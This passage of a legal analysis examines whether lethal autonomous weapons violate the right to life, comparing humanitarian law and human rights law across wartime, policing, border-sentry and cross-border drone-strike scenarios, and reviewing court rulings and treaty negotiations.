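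Elsewhere in the article, Heyns treats dignity as part of the right to life, which in his view protects a "dignified life" and not just survival. This gives the argument a basis in Article 6 but also makes it subject to the 1996 rule again. If dignity is part of what makes a killing arbitrary, humanitarian law determines what dignity requires in hostilities.

He also relies on a 2006 ruling of the German Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. The judges relied partly on the dignity of the people on board, even though shooting down the plane might save others on the ground. But the passengers were innocent civilians and the judges were applying the German constitution, so the case does not show that an enemy fighter has the same claim in war.

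Arkin's reply is hardest to answer here. If the machines would save many civilians, a ban would sacrifice those civilians for the dignity of people whom the enemy may lawfully kill anyway. Heyns responds that human rights law forbids torture even when it might save lives. That answer works only if killing by machine is an absolute wrong, like torture. States have expressly banned torture without exceptions, but they have not done so for killing by autonomous weapons.

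### A fighter who could have been captured

Suppose an autonomous drone is searching a district for members of an armed group during a civil war. It finds one alone in a farmhouse at night and kills him. A nearby patrol could have arrested him at no extra risk, but nobody considered doing so.

If humanitarian law displaces the right to life or always takes priority over it, the strike was lawful on the traditional view that a party may attack enemy fighters at any time. On the ICRC's contested view, it was unlawful if killing the fighter was manifestly unnecessary. Neither answer would change if a human pilot had fired. Shany, citing the law-of-war scholar Michael Schmitt, describes capturing an enemy when there is no duty to do so as an example of human discretion. In a 2013 reply to the campaign for a ban, Schmitt argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that their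 legality should depend on how armies use them. On that view, the fighter lost the chance that a human would choose to spare him, but he did not lose any legal protection.

If humanitarian law instead helps to interpret Article 6, the killing was probably not arbitrary, but the state has more to explain. The Human Rights Committee expects it to disclose whether it considered less harmful alternatives, and in this case it did not. The African Commission favours capture more strongly. Paragraph 34 of its general comment describes capture as the best way to respect the right to life where capture is possible and military necessity does not require lethal force, though the wording is closer to advice than to a prohibition.

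If human rights law applies in full, the strike violated the right to life because the man was not threatening anyone. A strike by a human pilot would have violated it too. Autonomy makes this standard harder to meet, since someone or something must assess the threat at the moment of firing, but it does not make the killing unlawful. The strike's legality would depend on the machine's role only under Asaro's argument or the argument from dignity.

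### What human rights bodies and weapons reviews require

In paragraph 65 of General Comment No. 36, the Human Rights Committee takes the view that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment", in war or in peace, until their use has been shown to comply with Article 6 and other applicable international rules.

Shany reads this as a call for a moratorium rather than a ban. He thinks human rights law can take account of compassion, dignity and transparency, whereas humanitarian law is concerned with whether the weapon can apply its rules. But he does not rule out that future weapons could satisfy Article 6 if states had enough evidence of their performance and adequate safeguards for supervision and accountability.

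The condition in paragraph 65 is partly circular, because deciding whether a weapon conforms with Article 6 in hostilities means going back to paragraph 64, and so mostly to humanitarian law. In practice, paragraph 65 puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon. Heyns had proposed the same in paragraph 109 of his report.

The African Commission goes further in paragraph 35 of its general comment. It states that new weapons technologies should be used in hostilities only if they strengthen the protection of the right to life, and that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force "should be subject to meaningful human control". It repeated the point about human control in a 2021 resolution published by AfricanLII. The Commission does not define meaningful human control, and it describes the general comment as setting out its perspective without creating new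 standards. In paragraph 32, it accepts that humanitarian law determines which killings in hostilities are arbitrary, but it does not explain why a strike that complies with that law would violate the right to life if it lacked such control.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires a state party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the Protocol or "any other rule of international law" applicable to that state would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review must therefore cover the right to life if the state is bound by a human rights treaty. The ICRC adds that reviewers must be able to understand and predict what an autonomous weapon will do, and must review it again if machine learning changes how it selects or attacks targets.

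These reviews are a limited safeguard. As Heyns notes, states conduct them internally and have no obligation to publish the results. If a state will use a weapon only in hostilities, the 1996 rule also means that reviewers who consider Article 6 will mostly repeat the same questions. The wider wording matters more if the state might also give the weapon to its police or send it to a place without armed conflict.

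## What changes when an autonomous weapon is used outside armed conflict?

Outside armed conflict, humanitarian law does not determine which killings are arbitrary, so the law enforcement standard of human rights law applies directly. An objection to autonomous weapons may therefore succeed in peacetime even if it fails in wartime because it demands more than humanitarian law does.

Heyns devotes only four paragraphs (82 to 85) of his 2013 report to the use of autonomous weapons outside armed conflict. He starts with armed drones, whose use spread easily beyond recognised battlefields. His main worry is targeted killing, where governments pursue suspected terrorists even in countries with no armed conflict, as if the whole world were one permanent battlefield. A government could also use the weapons at home to terrorise its population, put down demonstrations or fight "wars" against drugs.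 Heyns repeats the observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. He also sees a particular risk of arbitrary killing in ordinary policing, because he expects the machines to struggle to meet the stricter requirements of human rights law, but he does not explain in these paragraphs exactly where they would fail.

Police forces have already used or considered armed robots, though not autonomous ones. *Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence* (Gomes Beirão and Wouters, 2024) describes how police in Texas improvised in 2016, using a remote-controlled robot to kill. The San Francisco police later proposed a policy that would have allowed lethal remote-controlled robots in extreme circumstances. Gomes Beirão and Wouters expect pressure for autonomy to follow, because a machine can react faster than an officer with a remote control.

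### Force against a particular person

*Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017), a Geneva Academy briefing, makes the most detailed argument that autonomous weapons are unsuited to law enforcement. Brehm starts from the rule that a state must justify force against each individual in the circumstances at the time. Belonging to a category such as "intruder" or "escaped prisoner" is not enough to justify force against someone.

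Brehm relies partly on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights about shootings along the United Nations buffer zone in Cyprus. The authorities could not justify lethal force just by showing that the victim had ignored a warning, seemed to have a weapon or wore an enemy uniform. They still had to assess whether killing that person was absolutely necessary. A sensor might detect all three of these facts, and a programmer might put them into a target profile.

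The people who write such a profile in advance do not know who will match it, or why. Brehm concludes that a system cannot satisfy the right to life if it fits people into a predetermined process instead of considering them in real time. In her view, human agents must stay "constantly and actively (personally) engaged" in each use of force.

Brehm leaves room for one narrow case, taken from a later article by Heyns. In it, police have identified a hostage-taker who shows himself only for a split second, and software that recognises his face could fire before a sniper could react. The officers have already decided that they must shoot this man, and the software only determines when the shot is fired. Even then, Brehm would require constant human supervision and a guarantee that the system will not hit, for example, the man's brother or a hostage he has forced to hold a gun.

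Gomes Beirão and Wouters write more cautiously that autonomous weapons "may not" meet the requirement of individual assessment, because people partly program them in advance. The weapon would also have to judge someone's intentions very quickly and then work out how much force the threat required. They think states should refrain from using fully autonomous weapons, at least while these doubts persist. The Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36 places a similar burden of proof on states. That burden is heavier outside armed conflict, since a state cannot meet it by showing that the weapon complies with humanitarian law.

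Brehm's argument supports the need for an individual assessment, but it does not establish that a human must make it. The Cyprus cases concerned human shooters, so the judges had no reason to decide whether a machine could make the assessment instead. Her objection is decisive against a gun that fires at any warm human shape, but less clearly so against a system that responds to what a person does, because police officers also apply rules that others wrote in advance. However, an officer can notice a reason not to shoot that the rules do not cover, for example that the man waving a pistol is an actor on a film set. A state that wanted to replace the officer would need evidence that its machine could do this too.

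### Rights other than the right to life

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons infringe six obligations or principles: the right to life, peaceful assembly, human dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign Stop Killer Robots and wrote the report to support a new treaty. The report accepts humanitarian law as the lex specialis that defines which killings in war are arbitrary, so most of what the report adds concerns policing.

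The strongest legal support for a ban concerns peaceful assembly. In its General Comment No. 37 of 2020, the Human Rights Committee stated that fully autonomous weapons capable of lethal force against participants "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". General Comment No. 36 contains no such categorical rule. Crowds are especially difficult to judge because a peaceful march may include some violent people or meet violent opponents, and demonstrators may wear gas masks or carry mock weapons to make a point. Human Rights Watch adds that people may stay at home if they think an armed machine will be watching, so a government could suppress a protest without firing.

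Some other objections depend on how developers build the weapon. Training it may require mass surveillance, which would put privacy at risk before anyone deploys the weapon, though developers might find other data. Biased training data could lead the system to treat people from a racial minority, or people with disabilities, as more threatening than they are. Tests could reveal some of that bias, though perhaps not all. The right to a remedy is weaker if nobody can explain why the weapon fired. Investigators face the same difficulty in war.

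The argument from dignity, which resembles Heyns's, does not depend on how well the weapon performs. It faces one fewer problem in peacetime than in war, because humanitarian law no longer determines which killings are arbitrary. A court could treat the absence of a human decision as part of what makes a killing arbitrary, but it would still have to explain why a hostage-taker's dignity should prevail if a machine offered the only chance of saving the hostages.

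Human Rights Watch also predicts that machines will probably never read human behaviour as well as people do, and that they are unlikely to be able to talk a suspect out of violence. Some of these forecasts already look doubtful now that software can hold a fluent conversation. Its concern about how a suspect might react is harder to dismiss. Someone facing an armed robot may panic or not know how to show that he is harmless, and the system may misread his fear as a threat.

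### A machine that can wait

The main reply is that a machine has no life of its own to protect, so it can risk holding its fire. Heyns makes this point about war, but it seems even more useful in policing. An officer who sees a man reach into his jacket may shoot in self-defence, then find that he was reaching for a telephone. A robot could wait to see what he takes out, or move closer and try to restrain him.

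This advantage also makes lethal force harder to justify. Brehm points out that an autonomous sentry that removes the danger to the guards also removes one of the main reasons for shooting. Its fire could not be justified as self-defence, because damage to equipment is not a threat to life. It could fire lawfully only to protect someone else, such as a hostage or a passer-by, who might die if it waited.

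Keeping officers out of danger does not require autonomy. Gomes Beirão and Wouters observe that the argument about officers' safety applies equally to remote-controlled robots. If an officer can decide from a van whether the robot fires, the police stay at a distance and a human still makes the decision. To justify an autonomous weapon, the state would have to identify something that only autonomy provides, such as a faster reaction or the ability to work when the radio link fails.

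It would then need evidence that the machine could recognise an imminent threat from a particular person, give a warning people understood, try less harmful means and stop as soon as the danger passed. Tests would have to include people who are drunk, deaf, confused or frightened by the machine. As in war, good average performance would not excuse an unlawful killing.

Arming robots with rubber bullets, tasers or tear gas would not remove the problem, because these weapons can also kill. Gomes Beirão and Wouters expect states to be more willing to automate them because they seem less controversial. The police must arrange medical help for anyone they injure as soon as possible, so even a robot working alone would need people nearby.

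### One sentry in three places

Suppose an army mounts a gun on a tower and connects it to a thermal camera. The system fires at any human shape that crosses a marked line. There is a fence, and there are warning signs.

When the army installs the sentry gun on an active front to fight the enemy, humanitarian law governs its use. The people who activate it must be able to expect it to hit only lawful targets and not to cause excessive civilian harm. Brehm thinks a sentry can more easily meet this test if it targets objects such as tanks, within a small area and for a limited time. A human shape could be an attacking soldier, but it could also be a refugee, a medic or someone coming to surrender. The sentry might be lawful for an hour during an assault across an otherwise empty strip of land, if an officer is watching and can stop it when attackers surrender or fall wounded. If the army leaves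 it running for a month, it will probably be unlawful. The right to life under the Covenant usually leads to the same answer.

Brehm quotes a Samsung engineer on a sentry gun for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas: "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy." But North Korean defectors have crossed that zone, and a South Korean civilian once did too.

If the fighting ends and the army occupies the area, humanitarian law and human rights law both apply. The law enforcement standard governs routine security at the fence of a military post. The rules on hostilities would apply again if an enemy unit attacked the post. Using an autonomous sentry there would very probably violate the right to life, because it does not distinguish an attack from a farmer looking for a goat.

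A 2006 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights on landmines supports this conclusion, although the case arose inside Turkey and not in occupied territory. Turkish forces had mined the ground around their station, and a boy, Erkan Erol, lost a leg when he followed his sheep into the minefield. The court accepted that the mines were there to protect the station but still found a violation, because fences, signs and warnings to the villagers were "clearly insufficient" to keep civilians out of a minefield on their own grazing land. Brehm infers that a state using a weapon with such a broad target profile must actually keep out everyone it may not lawfully kill. An automated zone could still be lawful under the ruling, but few states could secure one that well.

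The law enforcement standard can apply even to captured enemy soldiers. Brehm argues that an autonomous sentry set to shoot any prisoner of war who tried to escape would be unlawful under both humanitarian law and human rights law. She cites the ICRC's 1960 commentary on the Third Geneva Convention, which states that guards may not open fire automatically even when a prisoner crosses a camp's "death line".

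On a border between two countries at peace, only human rights law applies, and the autonomous sentry is almost certainly unlawful. It would kill smugglers, migrants and lost hikers without checking whether they threatened anyone's life. Better software that targeted only smugglers would not make the sentry lawful, because smugglers also have a right to life.

The closest precedent is the East German border, which had mines and "automatic-fire systems", fragmentation mines that fugitives set off by touching a trip-wire on the fence. The former head of the border troops later argued that the mines lay in military exclusion zones behind high fences and clear warning signs. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights held that these devices and the orders to "annihilate border violators" flagrantly infringed human rights. The judges also considered that the border prevented almost the whole population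 from leaving. A state guarding an ordinary border could therefore try to distinguish its case, but it would still have to show how shooting a harmless person protected anyone from violence.

The border sentry might also kill a foreign soldier who had strayed across the line. Brehm argues that human rights law would still apply, even though an armed conflict between states can begin with very little force. In her view, such a conflict requires a human intention to use force against the other state, and the people who installed the sentry intended only to guard a border. The state therefore could not claim that the shooting itself had brought the more permissive rules into effect. But she accepts that the other state could reasonably assume the attack was deliberate, and its response might start a war.

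### A strike in another country

When a state operates abroad, the location of an attack may not settle which law applies. Suppose an autonomous drone searches a country at peace for members of an armed group. It identifies one from his vehicle, telephone and companions, and kills him as he travels to a market. The state that sent the drone claims to be at war with the group wherever its members are. Other governments reply that the group's few attacks never amounted to an armed conflict.

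As with the commander walking home, the strike is ordinarily lawful if there is a conflict and unlawful if there is none. Some scholars would apply the law enforcement standard this far from the fighting even during a conflict. Gloria Gaggioli and Robert Kolb, whom Brehm cites, would apply the rules on hostilities only where the violence is intense and the state has too little control over the person to arrest him.

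The drone's operators have already assumed an answer to this dispute by giving it a profile of group members, so the drone cannot resolve it. Brehm argues that humans must keep enough control to recognise which law applies and to change the operation if the situation changes. She mentions a proposal to program weapons to follow the stricter human rights rules whenever the law is unclear, but she doubts that anyone could adequately encode a whole body of law.

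Even if the strike breaches human rights standards, the man's family can rely on a human rights treaty only if he was within the attacking state's jurisdiction. The Covenant protects individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", which could mean that a person must meet both conditions or that either is enough. In paragraphs 107 to 111 of its 2004 Wall opinion, the ICJ adopted the broader reading and concluded that the Covenant also binds a state when it exercises jurisdiction outside its territory. The court based this on the Covenant's purpose, its drafting history and decisions of the Human Rights Committee, including cases in which Uruguayan agents had arrested people in Brazil and Argentina.

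That reasoning clearly covers a sentry in territory under long occupation. The opinion did not decide whether a state exercises jurisdiction over someone merely by killing him from the air. The Human Rights Committee has since said, in effect, that it does. Paragraph 63 of its General Comment No. 36 extends protection to people abroad if a state's activities affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. The United States rejects any application of the Covenant outside its territory.

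The European Court of Human Rights has been more restrictive. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), it considered Russian bombing and shelling during the five-day war of August 2008. It held that when enemy armies fight for control of an area "in a context of chaos", neither army controls the area or the individuals in it. The victims of the active fighting were therefore outside Russia's jurisdiction. The Court's press release, *Judgment in the case concerning the armed conflict* (2021), gives the vote as eleven to six.

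The judges acknowledged that they had sometimes found jurisdiction over people whom soldiers shot without first detaining them. In one of the Cyprus cases, Turkish or Turkish Cypriot forces had fired from close range into a crowd in the buffer zone. An autonomous border sentry that shoots someone just across the line would resemble that case more than a battle. But David Hart, a commentator whom Brehm cites, had objected in 2016 that if jurisdiction depends on distance, a court might be unable to review a sniper's killing of a civilian a kilometre away, but could review a killing by soldiers who had cornered their victims in an alley.

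In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the Court found jurisdiction over areas that Russia controlled and over its attacks on parts of Ukraine that it did not control. The Registry's summary describes these attacks as extensive, strategically planned, aimed at assuming authority and control, and "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". The judges also emphasised how exceptional the 2022 invasion was, so it is uncertain how much the ruling helps the family of someone killed in a single strike. Planning alone can hardly be enough to establish jurisdiction, since states plan most air strikes.

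Paragraph 353 is more useful to the family. There the Court repeated that jurisdiction can exist over isolated acts that involve proximity, or where a state has physical power over a victim's life "in a situation of proximate targeting". A drone that follows one man and kills him might fit that description. Autonomy complicates the argument because perhaps no official chose him. The legal scholar Nils Melzer has argued that a state with enough power to carry out a targeted killing also has enough power to owe its target respect for his life, but his definition of targeted killing covers only people the state has individually selected. Brehm answers that constant surveillance combined with a weapon ready to fire is a strong form of control, and that states should not escape their duties by removing humans from the decision. This seems right, because otherwise a state could reduce its duties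 to its victims by knowing less about them.

The strike would not become lawful just because the treaty did not apply. The customary rule on lethal force binds every state and, according to Melzer, is almost the same as the treaty rule. A strike without the other country's consent may also breach its sovereignty. But without the treaty, the family would lose access to its court or committee, which may be their only realistic way to challenge the killing.

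### Negotiations on new rules

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons of war. Because the CCW is a humanitarian law forum, its discussions focus on armed conflict. Human Rights Watch notes that some states have raised human rights law there, but Gomes Beirão and Wouters warn that new rules made within humanitarian law would not cover the police or private security firms. Such rules would also not cover the peacetime border sentry, the case that is most clearly unlawful under existing law.

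The lex specialis doctrine makes this omission easier to defend, because diplomats drafting rules for war can say that human rights law would add little. That is reasonable for hostilities, but it leaves policing to some other forum. Heyns recognised the problem in 2014, when he called for an approach that covered both bodies of law and gave both the CCW and the Human Rights Council a role.

In November 2026 the CCW's Review Conference gave its group of experts two more years to develop an instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Even a binding instrument would not cover law enforcement unless states extended its scope beyond armed conflict, the CCW's subject. Human Rights Watch wants states to negotiate a treaty that requires meaningful human control over any "use of force", a phrase it chose so that the duty would apply to police as well as soldiers. It also wants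 a forum that can decide by vote. The CCW requires consensus, which has repeatedly held up new rules. The UN General Assembly can take votes and deals with both disarmament and human rights. One of its committees voted on autonomous weapons in October 2026.

Some non-binding standards on artificial intelligence already cover part of the gap. Gomes Beirão and Wouters cite a 2021 UNESCO recommendation that people should not, as a rule, cede life and death decisions to AI systems. In 2023, Interpol and a UN crime research institute advised police that highly autonomous systems are "generally not recommended". Neither document specifically regulates weapons, and a police force that ignored them would breach a treaty only if it also violated a binding rule, such as the right to life.
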